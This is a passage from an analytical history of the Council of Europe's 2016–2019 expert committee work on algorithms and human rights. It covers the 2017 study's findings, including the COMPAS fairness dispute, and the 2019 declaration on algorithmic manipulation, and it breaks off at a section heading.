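# The Council of Europe's early work on algorithms and human rights, 2017 to 2019

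## The Council of Europe, its expert committees and the kinds of text they produce

The Council of Europe is an intergovernmental human rights organisation based in Strasbourg. Ten states founded it in 1949. During the period covered here, it had 47 members, including Russia, Turkey and every European Union state. Between 2016 and 2019, two of its small expert committees examined how automated decision-making affects human rights and what governments should do about it. They wrote a study of algorithms and human rights, a declaration on manipulation by algorithms, a study of responsibility for harm caused by AI systems, and a recommendation on algorithmic systems, which government ministers adopted in April 2020.

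The Council of Europe is separate from the European Union, but its name is often confused with those of two EU bodies, the European Council (heads of state and government) and the Council of the European Union (ministers). It has much less legal power than the EU, whose institutions can make law that applies directly in every member state. The Council of Europe can draw up treaties, which bind the states that ratify them, but otherwise it mostly gives advice. The EU could send representatives to the Council of Europe's expert committees on algorithms, but they had no vote.

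### How the Convention reaches private companies

The organisation's central treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights (the Convention), which binds all member states. They must secure the Convention's rights to everyone within their jurisdiction. A person who thinks a state has failed to do so can apply to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg after trying the national courts. The Court hears cases only against states, so nobody can sue a company such as Google or Facebook there.

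This looks like a serious gap, since private companies build and run most of the systems at issue. The Court has closed part of it by finding two kinds of duty in the Convention. A state's own police, courts and agencies must not violate rights (the negative obligation), and the state must also protect people from violations by others, including companies, by passing and enforcing adequate laws (the positive obligation). The first of the two expert committees summed up this doctrine in the final draft of its recommendation on internet companies, which it attached to the Council of Europe's *Meeting report* (2017). The committee based the protection of individuals "from actions of private parties" on the "horizontal effects" of human rights, meaning their effect between private persons.

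*K.U. v. Finland*, a case on the same committee's first reading list, illustrates the mechanism. In 1999 an unknown person placed a sexual advertisement on a dating site in the name of a twelve-year-old boy. The internet provider refused to identify its customer, and the Finnish courts found that they had no power to compel it. In 2008 the Court held that Finland had violated the boy's right to private life because Finnish law gave him no effective way to find the culprit. The Court held the state responsible even though a private person had done the harm and a private company held the evidence.

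The route is slow and available only after someone has suffered harm. Companies themselves have only a "responsibility to respect" human rights, a phrase from the non-binding United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. Both committees therefore split their recommendations into a chapter on what states must do and one on what companies should do.

### From mandate to adopted text

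The Committee of Ministers, representing the member states' governments, makes the Council of Europe's decisions. The foreign ministers seldom meet, and their deputies, in effect ambassadors in Strasbourg, do most of the work. Work on a new text begins when the deputies approve a committee's terms of reference, which set out its tasks, size, lifetime and budget in a few pages.

A steering committee sits between the ministers and the experts, in this case the Steering Committee on Media and Information Society (CDMSI). Under its mandate, the Council of Europe's *Steering Committee on Media and Information Society (CDMSI)* (2017), every government has one vote and the committee meets twice a year for three days. It covers freedom of expression, the media and internet governance, and also oversees work on data protection. This mandate influenced the AI texts. In September 2018, for instance,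 the experts asked that the study of responsibility include links to media freedom, "given the specific mandate of the CDMSI", according to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2018).

A subordinate committee of thirteen drafts the texts. It elects a chair and appoints one member as rapporteur to write each text. The rapporteur presents a draft, the other members review it, and a revised version follows some months later. The Council of Europe's *Rapport de réunion* (2018) includes a road map that sets out the many rounds of review planned for the recommendation on algorithms. The experts would discuss a first version in September 2018, and the CDMSI would comment that November. A revised version would go to the experts in March 2019 and to the CDMSI in June, with an open consultation over the summer. The experts would finish in September, and the CDMSI's bureau (its seven-member steering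 group) would consider the result in October. The full CDMSI could then approve the text at the end of the year, before it went to the ministers.

The process went almost exactly as planned. The consultation drew more than 50 sets of comments, some of them conflicting, according to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2019) on the experts' last session. The European Commission, which had no vote in the committee, sent comments from two of its departments. The members then went through the whole draft line by line and agreed on it by consensus on 24 September 2019. Members could still object in writing to the most debated paragraphs until 29 September, but none did.

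### What each kind of text can do

A study has the least legal force. It carries the authority of the experts who wrote it, and the ministers do not adopt it. In September 2019 they "took note" of two. But at their third meeting, the experts observed that because their study of responsibility was "non-normative", it might well go further than the draft recommendation and raise problems that the recommendation did not yet address (Council of Europe, *Meeting Report*, 2019).

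The ministers use a declaration to set out a concern and encourage states to act, but it creates no legal duty. A recommendation is not binding either, but it is much more specific about what governments should include in their law and policy. Under Article 15.b of the organisation's founding Statute, the ministers may also ask governments to report on what they have done about a recommendation, though a state that does nothing faces no penalty.

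Recommendations can still acquire some force indirectly, because the Court sometimes cites them when it interprets the Convention. In *Delfi AS v. Estonia* (2015), a case about a news site's liability for its readers' comments, the judges drew on a 2011 recommendation about what counts as media. But that depends on a suitable case reaching the Court. Of the four kinds of text, only a treaty is binding by itself, and only on the states that have ratified it, but neither expert committee had a mandate to write one.

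### MSI-NET, 2016 to 2017

The mandate of the Committee of Experts on Internet Intermediaries (MSI-NET), set out in the Council of Europe's *Committee of experts on Internet Intermediaries (MSI-NET)* (2015), ran from 1 January 2016 to 31 December 2017. The committee's main task was to prepare a recommendation on internet intermediaries, which are the access providers, hosts, search engines and social networks that stand between users and content. The second task listed was a study of "automated data processing techniques (in particular algorithms)".

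Seven of the thirteen members held seats for member states, and the Secretary General appointed the other six as independent experts. None of the thirteen held a post in computer science when the committee first met, in March 2016. At that meeting, the members elected Wolfgang Schulz, a law professor in Hamburg, as chair and Karmen Turk, a lawyer from Tallinn, as vice-chair. According to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2016), they made Matthias Kettemann of Frankfurt University rapporteur for the recommendation and Benjamin Wagner, who then ran a centre for internet and human rights in Frankfurt an der Oder, rapporteur for the study. Bertrand de La Chapelle directed a project on jurisdiction over the internet. Julia Hörnle, Sophie Stalla-Bourdillon and Dirk Voorhoof taught law. The remaining five were officials: Tanja Kerševan-Smokvina (Slovenia), Sabine Maass (Germany, replaced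 by Dörte Nielandt by the end), Arseny Nedyak (Russia), Pēteris Podvinskis (Latvia) and Thomas Schneider (Switzerland).

Outsiders could attend and speak. Campaign groups such as ARTICLE 19, which defends free expression, came regularly, but Facebook, Google and Twitter all sent apologies for the first meeting, and the members called for more intermediaries and technical people to take part. Facebook attended the second meeting, in September 2016, where the committee discussed first drafts of both texts, according to another Council of Europe *Meeting Report* (2016).

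The recommendation received most of the outside scrutiny. Members decided in March 2017 to hold a public consultation on it over the summer, according to the Council of Europe's *Report MSI-NET 3rd meeting* (2017), and 23 sets of detailed comments came back. The ministers adopted the recommendation on 7 March 2018. It contained about 60 obligations and suggestions for governments, according to New's *Council Of Europe Adopts Guidelines On Role Of Internet Intermediaries* (2018). The study had no public consultation. At their last meeting, in September 2017, the experts agreed that it should end with concrete proposals for states and urge the Council of Europe to do more work on the subject, with the aim of setting future standards. By late November, a mandate for that work was before the ministers' deputies.

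### MSI-AUT, 2018 to 2019

The successor, MSI-AUT for short, was a committee of experts on automated data processing and AI, and algorithms were now its main business. Its terms of reference, the Council of Europe's *Committee of Experts on Human Rights Dimensions of Automated Data Processing*, set three tasks for 2018 and 2019:

- to follow up the MSI-NET study, with a view to a possible standard-setting text;
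- to study how new digital technologies, including AI, may affect rights and freedoms;
- to study liability and jurisdiction in defamation law.

The third task has little to do with the other two and makes sense only as media policy. The members gave it to an outside consultant, Emeric Prevost. They interpreted the first task broadly and decided at their opening meeting to draft two texts under it, a recommendation and a declaration on manipulation, so the three tasks produced four texts.

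The committee was to hold four two-day meetings in two years, with a budget of €34,100 a year for travel, interpretation, translation and printing. It had half a senior and half a junior secretariat post. By comparison, the CDMSI, with a seat for each state, had €154,300 a year and six posts.

The committee again had thirteen members, seven in state seats and six independent. Luukas Ilves, of the Lisbon Council think tank, held the Estonian seat and chaired the committee. The other state seats went to Jorge Cancio (Switzerland), Natali Helberger (the Netherlands), Kerševan-Smokvina (Slovenia), Joe McNamee (Ireland), Evgenios Nastos (Greece) and Pierluigi Perri (Italy). The independent members were Schulz, now vice-chair; Abraham Bernstein, a computer scientist in Zurich; Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at Oxford; Seda Gürses, a computer security researcher in Leuven; Gabrielle Guillemin of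 ARTICLE 19; and Karen Yeung of Birmingham, who works across law, ethics and computing.

When the committee first met, only two of the seven members in seats for states, Cancio and Nastos, worked for a government. Helberger and Perri were law professors, and McNamee ran European Digital Rights, an association that campaigns for civil liberties online. McNamee and Perri later became joint rapporteurs for the recommendation. The committee was therefore more like an academic workshop with some campaigners present than a negotiation between states, and governments had their main influence one level up, in the CDMSI. This probably helps to explain how the experts reached consensus, though not all of them attended every meeting. According to the attendance lists, eleven members came to the first meeting, ten to the second, eight to the third and nine to the last.

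Schulz and Kerševan-Smokvina had also sat on MSI-NET, and Cancio, Guillemin and McNamee had attended it as outsiders. Industry was more visible this time, with Google and Deutsche Telekom attending the first meeting and Microsoft the other three.

### Parallel work and timeline

Other parts of the organisation also worked on these questions. In April 2017 the Parliamentary Assembly, which brings together members of national parliaments, adopted a recommendation on AI and human rights, based on a report by the French deputy Jean-Yves Le Déaut that also covered robots. The committee responsible for Convention 108, the Council of Europe's data protection treaty, issued guidelines on big data in January 2017 and on AI in January 2019. Alessandro Mantelero, who wrote the expert report behind the 2019 guidelines, attended three of MSI-AUT's four meetings. In December 2018 a body concerned with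 the efficiency of justice adopted an ethical charter on AI in the courts, a project MSI-AUT's members had heard about at their first meeting.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17–18 March 2016 | MSI-NET meets for the first time |
| 29–30 September 2016 | MSI-NET discusses first drafts of its recommendation and its study |
| January 2017 | The Convention 108 committee issues guidelines on big data |
| 27–28 March 2017 | MSI-NET holds its third meeting |
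| April 2017 | The Parliamentary Assembly adopts its recommendation on AI |
| 18–19 September 2017 | MSI-NET meets for the last time and settles both texts |
| 6–7 March 2018 | MSI-AUT meets for the first time; on the second day the ministers adopt the recommendation on internet intermediaries |
| 17–18 September 2018 | MSI-AUT discusses its first drafts (the heading of the meeting report has 18–19 September) |
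| December 2018 | The charter on AI in the courts appears |
| January 2019 | The Convention 108 committee issues guidelines on AI |
| 13 February 2019 | The ministers adopt the declaration on manipulation |
| 26–27 February 2019 | Conference on AI in Helsinki |
| 18–19 March 2019 | MSI-AUT holds its third meeting |
| Summer 2019 | Public consultation on the draft recommendation, open until 19 August |
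| 11 September 2019 | The ministers' deputies approve the mandate of a new committee on AI, CAHAI |
| 23–24 September 2019 | MSI-AUT meets for the last time and agrees on the recommendation |
| December 2019 | The CDMSI's scheduled review of the draft |
| 8 April 2020 | The ministers adopt the recommendation on algorithmic systems |

The Helsinki conference, "Governing the Game Changer", took place in 2019. Chochon (2019), in *Committee of Ministers*, an official notice on the declaration, dates it to February 2020, but the experts were thanked for their part in it in March 2019. The Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) was given a mandate to examine whether a legal framework for AI was feasible, according to the Council of Europe's *Meeting of the Ministers' Deputies on 11 September 2019* (2019). In December 2020 it concluded that existing law was inadequate and a new framework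 was necessary, according to Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021) in *Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law*. A treaty on AI opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Its entry into force required five ratifications, at least three of them by member states of the Council of Europe.

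## What the 2017 study on algorithms and human rights found

The Council of Europe published MSI-NET's study, *Algorithms and Human Rights* (DGI(2017)12), in 2018 and announced it on 22 March. Benjamin Wagner, the rapporteur, and the committee's other experts surveyed academic papers, press reports and case law, rather than running their own experiments, and asked which human rights the practices described in them might affect.

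### From ten recommendations to nine conclusions

The first draft, *Draft Report on the Human Rights Dimensions of Algorithms* (Wagner, 2016), was organized by area of use, including content filtering, crime prevention, insurance and smart cities. It ended with ten recommendations. The boldest was that governments should make every automated decision system in the public sector "fully transparent" and give the people affected whatever they needed to audit it.

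Five months later, *Study on the Human Rights Dimensions of Algorithms* (Wagner, 2017) rearranged the material by Convention article and dropped all ten. It kept the first draft's warning against reading the findings as a call to regulate software development, since limits on research and testing could themselves violate freedom of expression and thought.

The committee liked the new arrangement. According to the Council of Europe's *MSI-NET 3rd meeting* (2017), members asked for more examples, some mention of positive effects, and the addition of adaptability to the main characteristics of algorithms. They did not want "normative provisions". In September 2017 they partly reversed this position and settled on nine conclusions. These are weaker than the first draft on openness in government because they only encourage institutions to offer accessible explanations. But they add human rights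 impact assessments and certification, neither of which was among the ten recommendations.

### The decision around the algorithm

The experts used the media scholar Tarleton Gillespie's definition of an algorithm as an encoded procedure that turns input data into a desired output through specified calculations. Under this definition, an algorithm need not be software. The experts limited the study to digital systems that affect the public and help make decisions, and examined three properties of these systems.

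Automation lets an organisation make more decisions faster, often in the hope of making fewer errors, but people find the results hard to predict and the logic hard to explain afterwards. Data analysis finds correlations in large data sets without establishing what causes what. Bias can be in the data, where inspecting the program would not reveal it, and an operator's power may come from knowing the data set better than anyone else. Adaptability means that a machine learning system derives new rules from data. Even its operator may then not be able to predict the output, which makes it harder to hold anyone to account.

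The experts concluded that "the decision-making processes around algorithms" need more scrutiny than the algorithms themselves. A formula can harm people only when someone applies it to them. Designers choose the training data and decide how to handle false alarms, and users decide how much to trust the result. Google Flu Trends, a flu prediction service that attracted attention in 2011, was far less accurate than claimed. The experts attributed such episodes to design and human misjudgement more than to the algorithm as a tool.

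This reasoning also undermines the usual distinction between automated and human decisions. A moderator or official who formally decides may lack the time, context or skills to depart from what the system proposes, and so "rubber stamp" it. This matters in law because the draft of the modernised Convention 108 gave people a right not to be subject to a significant decision based "solely" on automated processing without a chance to give their views. An organisation might avoid such a rule by having an employee click "approve".

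The experts wrote that, whether or not a person was involved in the decision, no human being could give a reasoned argument for it. This was an overstatement, because much depends on workload and training, which an organisation can change. The experts also didn't settle where opacity comes from. They described learning systems whose solutions people may be unable to grasp, but a page later they called opacity often a design choice rather than a technical necessity.

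### Fair trial and the 79% figure

The survey of rights begins with Article 6 of the Convention, on the right to a fair trial. Predictive policing programs use police records to forecast where crime will happen or who will commit it. If officers have stopped and arrested some groups more than others, the records reflect that, and the program sends the police back to the same people. An officer's prejudice can be challenged, but it may pass unnoticed once it is part of a program that everyone considers neutral. The experts admitted that they did not know how common such systems were in criminal justice, and based their concern on the "mere potential" of their use.

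The study also covers programs that might one day support or replace judges. It describes replacement as premature because the "reliable prediction rate" was still "relatively low at 79%". That figure comes from *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues, 2016). The researchers collected 584 judgments: 250 on torture and inhuman treatment, 80 on fair trial and 254 on private and family life. They included equal numbers of violations and non-violations in each group, so guessing would score 50%. They reduced each text to the frequencies of its most common phrases of one to four words, and to clusters of related phrases, and trained a classifier to tell the two outcomes apart. The classifier was right 79% of the time on average.

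Aletras and colleagues wanted to know whether a program could forecast the outcome of a case from the application and the parties' briefs. They had no access to those documents, so they used the published judgments as a "crude" proxy, with the section announcing the outcome removed. The Court writes these judgments, including the account of the facts, which proved the best predictor. Aletras and colleagues conceded that the Court might word the facts to fit the result it preferred, but they thought this risk was limited because the Court mostly relies on facts that national courts have established and the parties seldom dispute.

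The cases the program classified were also heavily selected. In 2015 the Court rejected or struck out roughly 83,700 applications and delivered 891 judgments on the merits, and it does not report the rejected cases. So the program classified decided cases from the Court's own description of them, rather than predicting anything in the ordinary sense. Accuracy fell when researchers later trained similar models on the Court's older cases and tested them on newer ones.

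The experts were therefore right to be cautious, but accuracy was a poor reason for caution, because a reader may infer that 95% accuracy would be enough. They made a better argument on the same page, that overloaded judges may leave decisions to a support tool that wasn't designed to make them, because they believe it is objective.

### Privacy, expression and remedy

Under Article 8, on private life, the experts focused most on data that people never supplied. Two harmless facts about a person, compared with a much larger data set, can "breed" a third that the person could not have foreseen, which the experts called "baby data". They pointed to research at Stanford and Cambridge in which computers judged people's personalities more accurately than friends and family did. This weakens consent as a safeguard, because nobody can give informed consent to an inference that does not yet exist.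 Deleting or disabling cookies, the small files that record browsing, also gave limited protection. Research at Berkeley in 2012 found that as more users did this, companies turned to tracking methods that users cannot see.

Article 10 protects freedom of expression, so a state may block or remove content only under a law, for a legitimate aim and where necessary in a democratic society. Governments were instead urging platforms to remove "extremist" material voluntarily, with no clear legal basis, and a company can remove material that the state could not lawfully ban. Automated filters made this worse because they could not detect irony or critical analysis in 2017. Facebook and YouTube had adopted such a filter for extremist videos without publishing their criteria. The Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights cited the study on these filters in July 2018, according to the Business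 & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Council of Europe Commissioner for Human Rights to focus mandate on safeguarding* (2018).

The main figures in this part concern the Internet Referral Unit of Europol, the EU's police agency. In its first year, from July 2015, the unit assessed 11,000 messages on 31 platforms in eight languages, and the platforms reportedly removed 91.4% of the content. These figures count referrals by a police unit, and automation of the system was still being planned. In his first draft, Wagner expected automation within months, and in his second he reported it as done, but the final text mentions only reported "steps". The high removal rate does not show that the material was illegal, since the unit also handled posts that merely broke a platform's own terms. The figures are decent evidence that companies comply with informal requests, but they don't measure how often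 a filter makes mistakes.

Article 13 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees an effective remedy, so people whose posts are removed need a way to complain. The experts took this to include a reasoned decision on the individual case. On large platforms, however, software ranked complaints and often sent a post to a human reviewer only after many users had objected to it, and reviewers worked under time pressure. When YouTube took down a video of a European Parliament debate on torture, a member of that parliament complained. YouTube restored it within hours, and Google apologized. The experts doubted that other users would get the same response.

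The study accepted automation for the first step of a complaints procedure, provided the user could then go to a higher internal review and finally to a court. It gave thin evidence for its claim that Facebook, Google and Microsoft answered many types of complaint entirely by machine, citing two works, one by Wagner and one co-written by another committee member, Sophie Stalla-Bourdillon.

The discussion of freedom of assembly, under Article 11, is shorter and more speculative. A platform's software might leave some users out of calls to a protest, or the police might use predictions to arrest people before they gather.

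### Discrimination and the reoffending scores

European law distinguishes direct discrimination, where someone decides on the basis of race or sex, from indirect discrimination, where an apparently neutral criterion puts one group at a disadvantage without justification. The experts thought algorithms were arguably better than people at avoiding direct discrimination, since a program doesn't need to know an applicant's race. But it may find a proxy for race, such as neighbourhood, that matches it in 80% or even 99% of cases. They gave the example of a risk score used in bail decisions, which may count earlier arrests. If biased policing caused some of those arrests, the seemingly neutral score carries that bias into the bail decision.

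The study supported this with a May 2016 investigation by ProPublica, an American non-profit newsroom, and quoted its conclusion that the software was "biased against blacks". ProPublica's reporters obtained the scores that the software, called COMPAS, gave to more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked which of them faced new charges within two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated 45% of black people and 23% of white people as medium or high risk. Among those who did reoffend, it rated 28% of black people and 48% of white people as low risk.

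Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied in July 2016 that this was the wrong test. It argued that judges need to know how likely a defendant with a given score is to reoffend, and that this likelihood was much the same for black and white defendants. ProPublica's own data broadly support this claim. Among defendants rated medium or high risk, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended.

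Both sides had their numbers right. In autumn 2016 Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, and separately Alexandra Chouldechova, proved that such measures of fairness conflict whenever two groups reoffend at different rates, apart from special cases such as perfect prediction. Chouldechova's version takes one line. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, *V* the share of people flagged as risky who reoffend, and *M* the share of reoffenders whom the score misses. The share of non-reoffenders whom the score wrongly flags is then

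*p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *V*)/*V* × (1 − *M*).

If *V* and *M* are the same for both groups but *p* differs, the rate of false alarms must also differ. In the Broward data, *p* was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. That difference alone makes false alarms about 1.6 times as frequent among black defendants who do not reoffend as among white defendants who do not.

MSI-NET's experts had a year to consider this, but their study mentions neither Northpointe's reply nor the proofs. It also cites the finding in a passage on parole, although Broward County used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. Leaving out the reply and the proofs matters because the study presents bias as a result of flawed data. Better data would help, particularly since *p* depends on whom the police arrest. But as long as the groups' rates differ, somebody has to choose which kind of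 error to equalise. The law on indirect discrimination at least provides a way to question that choice, by asking whether anyone can justify the difference in treatment.

### Work, public services and elections

The part on social rights deals mainly with work. Employers were using software to hire, rate and dismiss people, and some fed customers' ratings straight into staff evaluations. Workers find bad scores hard to contest because they look like objective measurements. The experts acknowledged that human recruiters are also biased by race, class and sex. They wanted a higher standard of openness in public services than in business. Their example from public services was a Polish system for profiling the unemployed.

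Article 3 of the first Protocol to the Convention guarantees free elections. In relation to this right, the experts discussed targeted messages, a voting experiment that researchers ran on Facebook, and social bots, which are automated accounts that pose as people. One study of the 2016 American presidential election suggested that bots had harmed the political discussion online. The experts also identified a regulatory gap, because broadcasters face rules on political advertising and impartiality, but no equivalent rules covered the use of algorithms to predict voters' preferences.

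The study was less consistent about "filter bubbles", in which people see only what confirms their opinions. Wagner's first draft cited scholars who found little evidence for this concern, but the second draft left them out. The final version cites them again and describes the evidence for Europe as "mixed", yet its chapter on elections still opens by warning of "momentous effects" on democracy.

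The experts left out freedom of thought and the right to life, which autonomous weapons might threaten. They did say that autonomy and agency, meaning people's capacity to set their own goals and make their own decisions, overlap with privacy but are distinct from it. They added that human rights might need to be extended or reinterpreted to protect autonomy and agency.

### The case for restraint

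Some states already regulated algorithms in detail. Slot machine manufacturers in Australia and New Zealand had to submit their software to a regulator before selling a machine, under a standard that capped the statistical spread of a game's results. German law required any score that predicted a person's behaviour and was used to decide on a contract to be based on a scientifically proven statistical method. Wagner had used the slot machine example in 2016 to refute the claim that nobody can regulate algorithms. In the final text, the example shows the limits of licensing, which works where specialists know the quality standards of a narrow field. The experts doubted that licensing would transfer to the many changing settings in which algorithms now operate.

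*Algorithms and Human Rights* also gave reasons not to expect much from publishing source code. Companies treat their code as a trade secret, and in 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice refused to make a credit agency reveal its formula, though it let the claimant learn which data had gone into the score. Google changed its algorithm hundreds of times a year. People who know the rules can game them, and the code of a machine-learning system may not explain its results.

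The experts proposed "effective transparency", meaning that disclosure has to achieve the purpose for which someone demands it. Publishing more data may even obstruct that purpose. They suggested publishing the variables, the goal that the system optimises, the training data, the amount and type of data processed, and the average and spread of the results. They also mentioned zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that could let an operator show that a program has a certain property without revealing the program.

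The COMPAS case supports the idea but also shows that it is incomplete. ProPublica's reporters found the unequal errors without seeing the formula, but they needed individual scores matched with race and later charges. An average and a spread would not have revealed the errors. What to disclose depends on the suspected harm, and the experts did not say who should decide that.

The study concluded that "regulatory restraint" was warranted for the time being, because regulators lacked the expertise to write good standards and bad ones could damage rights. Greater transparency and accountability, alongside general rules not tied to any technology, were better first steps than direct regulation. The study also identified problems with these alternatives. Data protection authorities lacked money, and the popularity of the word "ethics" might be partly a tactic to avoid strict rules.

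### The nine conclusions

In substance, the experts concluded that:

1. public bodies and independent organisations should support research across disciplines into the effects of algorithmic decisions;
2. public bodies should answer for the decisions they base on algorithms, people harmed should have redress, and a human rights impact assessment should come before any use in public administration;
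3. new technology needs close monitoring, above all during elections, and states could try experimental rules if they track the effects;
4. the public should learn how algorithms work, with explanations from the institutions that use them and warnings about bias from the industry;
5. certification and auditing should be developed, and designers should build in respect for rights from the start;
6. states should not impose a general duty on internet intermediaries to monitor content automatically;
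7. governments should work out specific standards with the regulators of insurance, banking, credit reference and online trade;
8. new institutions and networks should examine the different forms of algorithmic decision-making, because public awareness will not be enough;
9. the Council of Europe should continue the work, with a view to setting standards.

The second conclusion would require a compulsory check in every area of public administration, which is a large piece of regulation, but it is compatible with restraint if restraint applies to rules about how private developers write software and the assessments bind the state in its own decisions. A government needs no special knowledge of machine learning to ask, before it buys a system, how that system will affect people claiming benefits. The assessments would also produce information, and the experts complained that there was "far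 too little" of it to make well-founded decisions. The practical difficulty is capacity, because the experts named nobody to review the assessments and had just described how states deprive their data protection authorities of resources.

Certification is harder to reconcile with the experts' doubts about licensing, though they asked only for its development. Their last demand conflicts with regulatory restraint. In the text before the nine conclusions, they called it "critical" to keep automation out of key areas where it is inappropriate from a human rights perspective. A state can keep automation out of its own offices by deciding not to use it, but it would have to pass a prohibition to keep it out of private hiring or insurance. The experts did not name any areas where automation is inappropriate or give a test for identifying them, and the demand is missing from the numbered conclusions.

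## The February 2019 declaration on manipulation by algorithms

The 2017 study did not cover freedom of thought, and it only briefly raised autonomy, as something distinct from privacy that human rights law might have to be extended to protect. MSI-AUT took up both. At their first meeting, on 6 and 7 March 2018, its members decided to write a declaration on manipulation. Ten days later, newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their knowledge. The ministers' deputies adopted the declaration on 13 February 2019. The experts had chosen the subject before the scandal broke, but the scandal probably helps to explain why 47 governments agreed on a text within a year.

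### From personal data to cognitive autonomy

The Council of Europe's *Declaration on the manipulative capabilities of algorithmic processes* (2019) opens with nine paragraphs of argument, beginning with the collection and use of personal data. People hand over personal information for small conveniences, and few know how much data their devices collect and generate. Companies use this data to train models that rank search results, predict and shape preferences, and sometimes experiment on users. Models can use readily available data to infer intimate details that a person never disclosed. Their operators can then sort people into categories, which may reinforce segregation and discrimination. They can also micro-target people by choosing messages for individuals or small groups based on their profiles.

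Developers give a system a goal, and the system searches for the best way to reach it. At a large scale, according to the declaration, this favours some values over others and changes the surroundings in which everyone, including people who don't use the system, takes in information and makes decisions. The ministers gave no example, but news is an obvious one. If a social network's ranking rewards outrage, editors write angrier headlines, and print readers see them too. Data protection law does little to protect those readers, since nobody has processed their data.

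Finally, the ministers wrote that machine learning tools can increasingly predict people's choices and also influence their emotions and thoughts, sometimes subliminally. Personalised persuasion may therefore weaken "cognitive autonomy", people's ability to form opinions and make decisions independently. Human rights and democracy rest on the belief that people are equal and independent moral agents, so this could also damage the foundations of the Council of Europe.

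The weakest step in the argument is from prediction to influence. A consultant whose model correctly predicts that a woman is anxious does not yet know which message would change her vote. The ministers cited no evidence for this step, and most of the later experiments concern it.

The declaration never mentions freedom of thought by name. It refers instead to a right "to form opinions and take decisions independently of automated systems", wording that appears in no article of the Convention. The nearest provisions are Article 9, on freedom of thought, and Article 10, which includes the freedom to hold opinions. The choice of words matters because Article 9 lets states restrict how people manifest their beliefs but allows no restriction on thought itself. If targeted persuasion interfered with thought in that sense, nothing could justify it, and governments would need to define precisely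 what counts as interference.

### What changed between the draft and the adopted text

The experts' working title referred to the manipulative "powers" of algorithmic processes. In September 2018 they narrowed the first draft to four messages, according to the Council of Europe: data raises problems beyond privacy, aggregated data affects people's surroundings, manipulation needs to be studied, and election rules need to be reassessed. In October the CDMSI's bureau agreed with the substance but wanted a style that policymakers and the public could understand, according to the Council of Europe's *Report of the 14th meeting* (2018). That advice had limited effect, since the adopted text still contains phrases such as "path dependencies" and "distributional outcomes".

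The experts' last version, the Council of Europe's *Draft Declaration on the manipulative capabilities of algorithmic processes* (2018), is dated 16 November. The full CDMSI approved it at the end of that month after "some textual amendments", according to the Council of Europe's *The Commissioner for Human Rights Dunja Mijatović at the Steering Committee*. The ministers then adopted the amended text "without change", as the Council of Europe recorded in March 2019. The CDMSI, where each government has a vote, therefore almost certainly made the changes between the experts' draft and the adopted declaration.

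| Subject | Draft, November 2018 | Adopted text, February 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| What machine learning can influence | a person's course of action | "emotions and thoughts" as well |
| Experiments on users | "computational" | "behavioural" |
| Use of algorithmic tools for commercial and political ends | "may be used" | "are widely used" |
| Legal guarantees | "appropriate" measures against interference | "appropriate and proportionate" measures against "illegitimate" interference |
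| Oversight | development, deployment and use | design as well |
| Economic power | "abuse of monopolies" | "abuse of position of market power" |

"Must" became "should" in seven places. The only remaining "must" concerns the duty to secure Convention rights, which already binds states. Governments thus strengthened the warning while weakening their own obligations. The word "illegitimate" also implies that some interference of this kind is legitimate.

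### What the ministers asked of states

The five lettered measures encourage states to:

- (a) give the problem attention at senior level, because it often falls between the mandates of existing authorities;
- (b) consider protection for data that goes beyond current ideas of personal data and privacy;
- (c) hold informed and inclusive public debates on where permissible persuasion ends and unacceptable manipulation begins;
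- (d) take appropriate and proportionate measures to ensure effective legal guarantees against illegitimate interference;
- (e) teach critical digital skills and make people aware of how much data their devices and platforms generate and what others use it for.

Only measure (d) could give a person something to rely on in court. Measure (b) is the most original because it addresses campaigns that target a neighbourhood, or everyone who watches a certain programme, without identifying anybody. But the ministers asked states only to consider whether such protection is needed.

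Outside the lettered list, the ministers wanted states to support research into how these technologies could increase autonomy, equality and welfare, and to create incentives for services that meet the needs of marginalised groups. They said that academics should study the effects on people of all ages and backgrounds, including their emotional well-being, and that industry should become fairer and more open as its influence grows. They also wanted states to examine whether they need stronger rules to secure democratic oversight of algorithmic tools.

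The passage on elections is more concrete. States should ensure that voters can get similar amounts of information about every political camp, and should protect them effectively from manipulation. Voters should also know the dangers of "political redlining", which occurs when campaigning "is limited to those most likely to be influenced". The term comes from American mortgage lending, where lenders marked in red the districts they would not serve. The definition is broad enough to include a volunteer skipping streets where everyone already supports the party, which parties did long before they had computers. This may be why the ministers did not ask states to ban redlining.

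### Three marks of manipulation and an anxious voter

Measure (c) also describes unacceptable manipulation, which may be subliminal, may exploit existing vulnerabilities or cognitive biases, and may encroach on the independence and authenticity of a person's decisions. The ministers joined these with "and/or" and did not say whether one is enough.

A hypothetical case shows how hard they are to apply. A party campaigns on burglary, and its consultants use browsing data to predict which voters are anxious. Those voters see a film of a masked man forcing a back door at night. The film carries the party's name and a correct figure for local burglaries. Everyone else sees an advertisement about taxes.

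On a strict reading, the film isn't subliminal, because the voter can see it. But she can't see that it was chosen for her based on a prediction about her anxiety. If hidden selection is enough to make an advertisement subliminal, then much online advertising is subliminal.

Exploiting a vulnerability seems to fit better, but the ministers did not define vulnerability, and an anxious temperament is common and isn't an illness. The film might even benefit the voter if it prompts her to buy a better lock. The consultants will also misjudge many people. A calm man who receives the film by mistake has no such vulnerability to exploit, although the party tried to treat him the same way.

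The film doesn't take away a voter's independence just because she would have chosen differently without it, since the same is true of any advertisement that works. A woman who has worried about crime for twenty years may think the film addressed her own concerns, while her neighbour may regret her vote a week later. One possible test, which the ministers did not propose, is whether each woman would stand by her decision after learning how the party had selected her.

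If the party had made up the burglary figure, most people would readily call the film manipulative. Yet deception is not on the list, unless it comes under the vague wording about authenticity. The election passage is more useful here, because calm voters never see the party's message on burglary. The party's rivals and the press may not see it either, in which case they can't answer it.

### The Facebook experiment and Cambridge Analytica

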